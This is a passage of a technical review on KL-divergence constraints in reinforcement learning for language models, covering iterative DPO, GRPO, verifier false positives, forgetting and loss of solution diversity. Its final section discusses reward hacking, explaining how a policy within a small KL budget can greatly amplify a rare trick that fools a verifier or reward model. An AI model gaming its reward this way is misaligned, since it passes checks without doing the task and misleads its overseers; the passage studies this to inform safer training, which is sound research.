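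The choice of reference policy is unclear too. An appendix to the paper defines the reference as the policy from the previous round. If the figures use that definition, they cover only one of the four rounds. The benchmark scores suggest that the figures are either per token or for a single round. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0031 nats per response from the starting model would limit the average change in pass rate to 3.9 percentage points, but accuracy on MATH500 rose by 7.5 points in the N = 2 run, from 29.0% to 36.5%. This is weak evidence because the benchmark used greedy decoding, in which a tiny change in probabilities can change the whole answer.

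For comparison, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports the divergence of a DPO run, measured on reference solutions to an extraction task. The divergence rose to 0.083 nats per token and then levelled off, although the margin between preferred and rejected responses kept growing. The paper calls this mild drift, but it is more than ten times the largest figure from Rao and colleagues. Results from eight random seeds ranged from 0.071 to 0.093. Rao and colleagues give no such range, so it is hard to tell whether the small gap between PACE and N = 2 is real.

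Testing the lower bound directly would require measuring the pass rate and the divergence on the same hard training problems, before and after a round. Even a precise average over MATH500 would not provide these measurements.

Moving further from the starting model can also help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared an updated reference with a fixed one in iterative DPO. Gemma-1.1-it-7B scored 83.9% and 51.2% on two mathematics benchmarks with the updated reference, and 79.9% and 48.0% with the fixed one. With the updated reference, a KL coefficient of 0.1 worked better than 0.01 or 0.5, so the best result came from a moderate constraint on each round and no direct constraint on the total divergence from the starting model.

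### False positives among rare successes

Rao and colleagues have a second argument against a large N, which is that rare successes are more likely to be false positives. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability α, and the verifier accepts every correct response and a fraction ε of the incorrect ones. The pass rate is then

p = α + (1 − α)ε

and false positives make up a share (1 − α)ε / p of the accepted responses. The first equation gives 1 − α = (1 − p)/(1 − ε), so the share is

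[ε / (1 − ε)] · [(1 − p) / p]

If the verifier accepts 1% of incorrect responses (ε = 1%), false positives make up 1% of accepted responses at a pass rate of 1/2, 15% at 1/16 and 49% at 1/50. The share rises because correct responses become scarcer while the verifier accepts incorrect ones at the same rate. At a pass rate of 1%, every accepted response is a false positive.

N does not appear in this formula, but as with the KL bound, a larger N matters because it lets harder problems into the training data. With the earlier estimate p = 1/N, the share is (N − 1) · ε/(1 − ε), capped at 1. Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share rises with N when the true pass rate is uncertain.

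The result covers only the hard problems that a larger N adds. A larger N also adds problems that the model nearly always solves, because a preference pair needs a rejected response as well as an accepted one. Accepted responses to these easy problems are mostly sound, so the share of false positives in the whole training set rises more slowly than the formula implies.

To check the prediction, Rao and colleagues drew eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. In the two harder groups, all the earlier attempts had failed. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group each response came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each.

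| Share judged to be false positives | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The values in all three rows rise, and the gap between 28% and 49% is too large to attribute to chance with samples of 100. Every response had matched the reference answer, so the reviewers were mostly finding bad reasoning, not wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, a response becomes incoherent before giving the expected answer, 2.414.

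The increase is much smaller than the formula predicts for a constant ε. If the pass rates in the three groups are roughly 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the 28% in the first group implies that the verifier accepts about 22% of unsound responses. The formula would then give 84% for the second group and 100% for the third. To match the observed shares, ε would have to fall to about 10% in the second group and 7% in the third, perhaps because a flawed attempt at a harder problem is less likely to end on the right answer. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a constant ε is a simplification.

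A larger N also adds many sound solutions. In the main Qwen3-8B runs, the number of pairs rose from 3,403 at N = 2 to 10,211 at N = 8. If the mathematicians' figures apply to these pairs and all the added problems are hard ones, the overall share of false positives rises from 28% to about 38%, while the number of pairs with a sound preferred response rises from about 2,500 to 6,300. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.7% for N = 2 and 56.9% for N = 8, so the extra false positives did no visible harm on these benchmarks.

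### Training with corrupted answers

In a harsher test on Llama, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". A model that drew 16 samples was far more likely to produce a response matching a corrupted answer. The "noise hit rate" in the table measures how often this happened.

| | Noise hit rate | Accuracy after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
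| N = 2 | 4.3% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| N = 16 | 28.1% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| PACE | 4.9% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

PACE finished highest, and N = 16 lost accuracy in the last round, but N = 2 did worst by far despite having the lowest noise hit rate. Rao and colleagues attribute this collapse to a lack of training signal, since corruption removed 11.8% of the N = 2 run's pairs. That explanation is incomplete, because PACE lost 13.7% of its pairs and kept improving. The test shows that a large N finds more responses that match wrong labels, but not that finding them makes the final model worse than drawing only two samples would.

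With correct labels, accuracy in the N = 16 run also declined, from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth, while PACE's rose from 19.8% to 22.2%. Rao and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating false positives, but iterative DPO can also deteriorate for other reasons. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), standard iterative DPO reached a win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1-nano in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. With a weighted average of earlier models as the reference, the win rate kept rising and reached 38.8%.

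### Larger groups in GRPO

With GRPO, by contrast, sampling more responses per problem can lower divergence from the reference model. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Divergence fell as group size increased from two to four to eight responses. Accuracy improved clearly from two to four and only slightly from four to eight. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model trained with groups of two and no KL penalty drifted far from the reference and performed poorly.

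The two results are compatible because the algorithms use extra samples differently. In iterative DPO, a question supplies one pair whether the model wrote two responses or 16, so a larger N mainly adds questions and therefore updates. GRPO averages over the whole group, so extra responses reduce the noise in each update, and that noise moves the model in directions that do not improve its answers. The benefit should level off sooner on easier problems. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a prompt with a pass rate of one half needs about 10 responses to reach 95% of the large-group gradient, while a prompt with a pass rate of 5% needs 69.

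In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the largest increase in N. They continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, using either 16 or 512 responses per prompt.

| | Before | N = 16, 134 hours | N = 512, 123 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.69 | 62.02 | 62.85 |
| Code | 52.00 | 52.74 | 53.48 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 61.29 | 61.45 | 62.82 |

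The gains were small but consistent, and they continued with further training. Sampling 512 responses per problem did not destabilise the model, even though it allows training on problems with pass rates well below 1%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of N, because the larger run also used a quarter as many prompts per step and a higher learning rate.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit by analyzing a single update to one token's probabilities. Raising the probabilities of the correct tokens that the model sampled and lowering those of the incorrect ones always increases the total probability of correct tokens. The update also shifts the probabilities of tokens that the model did not sample, which can reduce the total probability of correct ones. For a token with probability p, the expected size of this shift depends on p²(1 − p)^N, which shrinks as the number of samples, N,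 grows. On this account, a larger N protects correct tokens that a small sample would have missed.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that GRPO improved with group size, mainly because fewer groups had the same reward for every response. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 16. Average accuracy rose from 59.8% to 61.1% on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, but fell from 52.8% to 50.1% on code with Seed-Coder-8B.

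Ren and colleagues got better results by using the extra samples for corrections. Their method, CIPO, shows the model one of its earlier attempts, usually without the correct answer, and then samples eight more responses. It reached 64.4% on mathematics and 54.3% on code. CIPO keeps the earlier attempt in the prompt during training, so the model learns correction as a separate skill alongside ordinary problem solving, whereas PACE trains the model to write the corrected solution from the question alone. The result supports the broader idea behind PACE, that failures can be more useful than additional samples, but it does not show whether correction works by reducing KL divergence.

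### The amount of training as a cause of drift

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) kept the group size at eight and varied the number of prompts per batch. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without a KL penalty and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Without clipping, runs with 512 responses per batch collapsed after 648 updates, and runs with 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80. Both collapsed after a similar total number of responses, between 30,000 and 50,000.

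Li and colleagues suggest this happens because a run fails once its weights have drifted a certain distance in a consistent direction. Their scaling rule keeps the drift per response constant, so runs with different batch sizes reach that distance after about the same number of responses. They measured weight drift rather than KL divergence, and they did not vary N. Still, the result is a reason to compare runs at equal amounts of training before attributing a larger divergence to the sampling method. Rao and colleagues do not do this in their main KL comparison.

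### Training only on successes

The choice of responses to train on also affects divergence when N stays the same. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT++, drawing four responses per prompt. RAFT++ trains only on accepted responses and adds clipping to an earlier method, RAFT. Early in training, RAFT++ moved away from the initial model and gained accuracy faster than GRPO. After about 100 iterations its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

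RAFT++ and GRPO finished close together, at 56.1% and 56.3% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 27.6% and 28.4% on Llama-3.2-3B. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety in the model's responses, which leaves fewer new solutions to learn from. When they loosened the upper clipping limit to preserve variety, RAFT++ did better late in training. The faster initial drift was therefore a sign of faster learning, and the later problem was the loss of variety.

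Earlier experiments with learned reward models had similar results. *RAFT* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, kept the best of eight responses. A stronger KL penalty reduced the divergence from the initial model and lowered the reward slightly, from 2.14 without a penalty to 2.03 at the highest setting. *Back to Basics* (2024) used two samples per prompt to compare RAFT with RLOO, which also learns from the worse responses. With a weak penalty, both methods ended at the same divergence, but RLOO achieved a higher reward. With stronger penalties, RAFT achieved a lower reward and diverged further than RLOO. Adding noise to the rewards also harmed RAFT's performance more.

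One experiment suggests that rare successes do not by themselves cause runaway drift. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every response from a 1,000-step run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with MaxRL, an algorithm that weights each prompt by 1/p, where p is its pass rate. A prompt with a 1% pass rate therefore gets 50 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, yet the run trained successfully. When they restarted from the base model and repeated the same updates on the saved responses, accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero within 100 steps. In a similar test on a smaller model, the per-token KL divergence from the policy that had generated the responses grew by several orders of magnitude.

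Their explanation splits the update for one prompt into two parts. If μ generated the responses, μ₊ is μ conditioned on success, and π is the model in training, then the update increases

−D(μ₊‖π) + D(μ‖π)

The first term pulls π towards the accepted responses. The second, which comes from subtracting the average reward, pushes π away from μ. This second term has no effect on the gradient when π and μ are identical, but once they differ, each update makes the next push stronger. When Sheng and colleagues instead trained on all the saved responses by ordinary imitation, which reduces D(μ‖π), the model's accuracy closely followed that of the original run.

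This mechanism may also affect iterative DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses that an older policy generated. Before generating new responses, the N = 16 run on Llama made about three times as many updates as the N = 2 run. If old data contributed to the decline, generating new responses more often would help even without reducing N. Rao and colleagues did not try this.

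## Experiments on what drift costs in forgotten skills and lost solutions

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section resemble the training problems, so a model could do well on them while getting worse at other tasks. Training on chemistry questions, for example, might make a model worse at writing code. Training can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces, so that it is right more often on the first attempt but solves fewer problems when it can make hundreds of attempts.

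### Does divergence predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models with different settings, some by GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on saved solutions, which for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost almost nothing on these benchmarks, while the supervised models had lost a good deal, most of all after training on mathematics.

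Retraining a language model hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in a small network. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then only on the digits, using the parity task described earlier (ParityMNIST). They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

The GRPO runs and the runs with two arbitrary sets of supervised labels all fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained at most 58% and changes in internal activations at most 55%. In the language models, the quadratic fit on KL explained only 71%, which the paper attributes to noise in the estimates.

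The divergence in these fits is D(base‖trained), the opposite order from the usual RLVR penalty. The order hardly mattered in the toy setting, where D(trained‖base) gave an R² of 0.93, but it can matter a lot when successes are rare. Suppose the base model passes a prompt 1/16 of the time, and training preserves its relative proportions among accepted responses and among rejected ones. As the pass rate rises from 90% to 99.9%, D(trained‖base) goes from 2.18 to 2.76 nats, while D(base‖trained) goes from 1.93 to 6.24 because the base model's usual failures become improbable under the trained policy. A model can therefore reach a high D(base‖trained) by becoming reliable at a hard problem, and it is unclear whether that part of the divergence causes any forgetting.

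A third factor might explain the correlation, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the cause with an intervention. They drew "oracle" labels from the success-conditioned policy, which is the always-correct policy closest to the starting network. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than GRPO, while supervised training on the outputs of a GRPO-trained network caused as much forgetting as GRPO. In this setting, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training algorithm.

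They also compared four algorithms on the chemistry questions. The table shows how far each one moved the model for a given accuracy.

| | Accepted responses only | Accepted and rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| New responses from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce: small divergence | GRPO: small divergence |
| Saved responses from other sources | Supervised fine-tuning: large divergence | SimPO: large divergence |

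1–0 Reinforce gives accepted responses a weight of 1 and rejected responses a weight of 0, so the model learns to imitate only its own correct answers. Training this way kept the model about as close to the base model as GRPO did and preserved old skills about as well. Training on successes therefore need not cause large drift, at least when the model keeps generating new ones. The GRPO runs drew 64 responses per prompt, so a large group did not cause large drift either.

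### How fresh the samples have to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model has to generate new responses during training to limit forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average drop in scores on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety benchmarks. After training on general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks when trained to imitate a larger model, and none when trained with GRPO.

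Training a model on its own correct answers also caused severe forgetting when those answers were old. In what Chen and colleagues call Self-SFT, the initial model writes five responses to each prompt and then trains for two epochs on the correct ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on general knowledge, more than the 28.9 points it lost by imitating the larger model. But when Qwen models wrote new responses at the start of every epoch, they forgot little or nothing and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised training. Both procedures train a model only on its own correct responses, so the harm seems to come from fitting the same old responses for too long.

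Removing the KL penalty made little difference to how little the GRPO models forgot, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues had also seen little forgetting without a penalty. Divergence and forgetting can therefore both stay low even when nothing in the objective limits divergence.

Chen and colleagues then checked how well D(base‖trained) predicts forgetting in their own runs, and found a correlation of only 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct without any forgetting. Self-SFT on general knowledge produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but the model's scores on other tasks fell by 14 points. Pooling the tasks probably explains part of the weak correlation, since every method diverged much more on Countdown than on the other tasks.

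A larger divergence can also come with less forgetting within one task. On general knowledge, imitating the larger model produced three times as much KL divergence in the same Qwen model as Self-SFT did, but slightly less forgetting. In the two models for which the paper lists divergences, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence therefore distinguished GRPO from supervised training, but it poorly predicted which supervised run would forget more.

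Unlike these experiments, a simulation in *Retaining by Doing* varied how far the model had to move to learn the new task, which is the main concern with rare successes. It modelled the policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old skills and one for the new task. Updates that minimise D(new‖target), as reinforcement learning does, shifted the new-task curve to its target and left the other almost intact. When Chen and colleagues moved the target further away, the same updates began to erode the old skills. A one-dimensional simulation is weak evidence about language models, but it is a reason not to assume that fresh samples prevent forgetting however far the model has to move.

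### Learning several tasks in a row

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test and found that reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the base models did poorly.

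They argue that a KL penalty measured on the current task is aimed at the wrong prompts. If π_old is the model before training on a new task and π is the model afterwards, the average reward on the old task can change by at most

B · √(D(π_old‖π) / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, and the divergence is for whole responses, averaged over the *old* task's prompts. The limit again follows from Pinsker's inequality. Divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such limit, because a model can change a lot on navigation and hardly at all on medical questions, or the reverse.

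The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks for Qwen3-VL-4B, in per cent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

| | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

GRPO lost 10.9 points between the two measurements, about half as much as supervised fine-tuning. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning forgets less, but the loss can still be serious. The KL penalty raised this model's final accuracy by nearly four points. Luo and colleagues report that this benefit was inconsistent across three model sizes, but that the penalty always made new tasks harder to learn.

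CPO, the paper's own method, works without data from the old tasks. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises changes to them during later tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. CPO also kept the KL divergence on the earlier tasks' prompts well below GSPO's, as the bound would suggest. The total amount of weight change predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*, but CPO's success suggests that which weights change matters a great deal.

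### Better on one attempt, worse on many

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so pass@1 is the pass rate itself. Training can raise the average pass@1 over a set of problems while lowering the average pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26% and its average pass@256 is 99.7%. If training raises the first pass rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@256 drops to 50%.

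The usual KL penalty does little to prevent such losses. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 45% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. A policy that always succeeds and keeps the nine-to-one ratio has a D(new‖reference) of 0.69 nats. If the policy abandons geometry, the divergence rises only to 0.80, because responses that the new policy never produces add nothing to it. At β = 0.01, the extra penalty is about 0.001.

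D(reference‖new) would be infinite both for a policy that never used geometry and for one that dropped only the failures. Applying it to every problem would therefore preserve mistakes along with valid alternatives. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DPH-RL that avoids much of this problem. Before training, DPH-RL samples eight responses to each problem from the base model and sets aside the problems that the base model nearly always solves. On these, the new model trains only to stay close to the base model's saved correct responses. On the remaining problems, it learns from the verifier with no KL penalty.

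They tested two divergences on the easy problems, D(reference‖new) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The latter is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of the two. The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Bird, a set of database queries. Spider is another such set, and the last column averages many-attempt scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

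| | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Penalty on D(new‖reference) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, D(reference‖new) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the training task, both directions of KL preserved pass@16 about equally well, and neither restored it to its original level. They differed on other tasks, where DPH-RL lost far less on Spider and almost nothing in mathematics. However, DPH-RL also applies the divergence term only to easy problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Li and colleagues' tests of divergences intermediate between the two directions provide better evidence that direction matters. As these divergences came closer to D(reference‖new), pass@16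 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% and then 83.6%.

Li and colleagues kept more of the reference model's behaviour by applying both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to all 8,958 problems. Pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but one-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO.

### Rare correct answers and group size

A GRPO group can reinforce common solutions to a problem without containing a single example of a rarer one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability of this. If the pass rate is p and the rare solutions have a combined probability of τ, the probability that a group of N produces an update but misses them all is

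(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N

The first term is the probability that no response uses a rare solution. The other two subtract the groups in which every response passes or every response fails, since those groups produce no update. For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the result is 48% at N = 2, 84% at N = 8, 52% at N = 32 and 8% at N = 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes, where updates are frequent but can lower the probability of correct answers that the group missed, an effect Liu and colleagues described in *BroRL*.

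Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using different group sizes. The last column shows how much log-probability the model lost on a fixed set of correct responses that were rare under the base model.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss on rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| N = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| N = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
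| N = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| N = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| N = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Pass@256 was lowest at N = 8, where rare correct responses had also lost the most probability, and both measures improved between N = 8 and N = 32. Larger groups find more rare successes, so the damage should have kept growing with N if learning from those successes were the main cause.

Coverage can fall even when each problem has only one accepted solution. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with a single accepted route each, and success over many attempts still fell during GRPO training. Learning some mazes must have made the models worse at others, much as training on one task causes forgetting on another.

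### Whether easy or rare successes do the damage

Plyusov and colleagues propose F-GRPO, which reduces the influence of easy problems. In its usual setting, it multiplies a group's advantages by the square root of the share of responses that failed. In a group of eight, this leaves 94% of the advantage when one response succeeds and 35% when seven do. At this group size (N = 8), F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%.

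F-GRPO reduces the influence of easy problems but also makes the average update smaller, so either change could explain its improvement. Lowering the learning rate by a matching amount, without favouring any problems, raised pass@256 to 69.2%, so most of the improvement in mathematics may have come from smaller steps. An ordinary KL penalty raised pass@256 further, to 72.0%, with pass@1 almost unchanged at 37.2%. The usual penalty can therefore preserve solutions even though it only weakly penalizes dropping them. On unrelated benchmarks, the choice of problems seems to have mattered more. Pass@256 there was 63.3% with F-GRPO, 60.0% with the KL penalty and 57.9% with the lower learning rate, compared with 70.7% before training.

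Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model on easy and hard problems separately. They argue that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems for which a set number of its eight responses were accepted: zero, one, four or eight. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's level in the run with zero accepted responses. In the other runs, it tended to fall further as the number of accepted responses increased.

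The run with no successes gave the model no correct answers to imitate, so it does not show that learning from rare successes is safe. The reward was −1 for a failure and +1 for a success, so a group of eight failures still produced an update, which made those wrong answers less probable. GRPO would have skipped these groups, and also groups of eight successes. Not all the problems in this run were too hard for the model, since a problem with a 5% pass rate yields no success in eight attempts 66% of the time.

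Results from BBG, Chen and colleagues' own training method, are more informative about rare successes because BBG does learn from them. It gives problems with zero, one, two and three successes relative weights of 67, 23, 7 and 2, and ignores the rest. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, BBG raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%. Pass@256 fell to 74.6% with a similar method that lacked this weighting, and to 68.7% with plain reinforcement learning. The paper reports one training run per method, so small differences may be noise, but the gap of nearly ten points between BBG and plain reinforcement learning is less likely to be.

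The timing of the losses also suggests that easy problems contribute to them. Over 20 epochs of ordinary training, the share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Repeatedly training a model on problems it already solves therefore seems to narrow the range of solutions it produces more than learning from rare successes does. This makes KL divergence a limited measure of lost solutions. Raising a pass rate from 1/16 to 90% requires at least 2.18 nats, whereas a policy that already solves a problem every time can drop a tenth of its valid solutions for about 0.1 nats. A KL limit can therefore block learning from rare successes while allowing the more harmful training on solved problems.

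## Whether staying near the reference prevents exploitation of verifier errors

Engineers first adopted the KL penalty partly to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. Verifiers make errors too, and a policy that learns to produce false positives receives the same reward as one that learns to solve the problem. This is called *reward hacking* when the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. A KL penalty can prevent some kinds of reward hacking but preserve others.

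### Reward curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before it starts exploiting a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

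The gold score first rose and then fell, although the policies were still getting better by the proxy's standard. Two formulas fitted the curves, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, the gold score loses its whole gain at about 7.4 (e²) times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

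These curves do not give a KL limit that is safe in general. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to make it fall, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. In the runs that varied the strength of the KL penalty, a stronger penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence from the reference. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

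*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reward overoptimization in reinforcement learning to methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference policy. With a budget of K nats and M comparisons, the gain in true reward is then at most about

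σ · √(2 · min(K, ln M))

This leaves out a factor for how many of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. The limit in K comes from a standard inequality, which caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The tightest cap, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier curves. The limit in M arises because the data can at most identify the best response it covers, and the highest of n normal draws grows like √(2 ln n). Doubling the data therefore supports only about 0.69 nats more divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variance.

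How a policy moves away from the reference can matter as well as how far it moves. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the judge. Replacing the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, i rounds of this have the same optimum as a single fixed reference with a penalty of β/i, but no fixed penalty they tried did as well.

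None of these curves carries over directly to answer-matching verifiers, which do not become less reliable on unusual responses.

### What a KL budget permits

The two-outcome bound used earlier for pass rates applies to any behaviour, including a trick that fools the verifier. The table gives the highest probability the behaviour can reach.

| Probability under the reference | Limit of 0.02 nats | Limit of 0.1 nats | Limit of 1 nat |
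|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.6% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.63% | 2.3% | 15.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.29% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

If the reference uses a trick once in 10,000 responses, a policy within a KL divergence of 1 nat per response can use it in more than 15% of its responses. For a 500-token response, 1 nat is only 0.002 nats per token, which would look harmless on a training dashboard. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

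The table applies equally to correct solutions, so a tighter limit restricts them as well as false positives. Suppose the reference solves one prompt 1% of the time, so that solving it every time requires 4.61 nats. On a second prompt, the reference is right half of the time and produces a false positive 1% of the time, so 4.61 nats is enough for the policy to produce only false positives. Any single limit that allows the first change also allows the second.

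### Heavy-tailed errors and the chi-squared penalty

A KL limit gives even less protection when the reward has no upper bound. Errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence without being any more useful than the reference.

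For example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³. An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand has a divergence of only 0.034 nats, yet its average reward rises by at least 1,000. The other 99.9% of its responses are the same as before, so its true quality hardly changes. If the error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.26.

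The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. It also does not apply to a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, because a false positive never gets a higher reward than a correct answer. With such a verifier, the shift in the example would add at most 0.001 to the reward. The problem could still arise in tasks with open-ended scores, such as a reward for how much faster a program runs.

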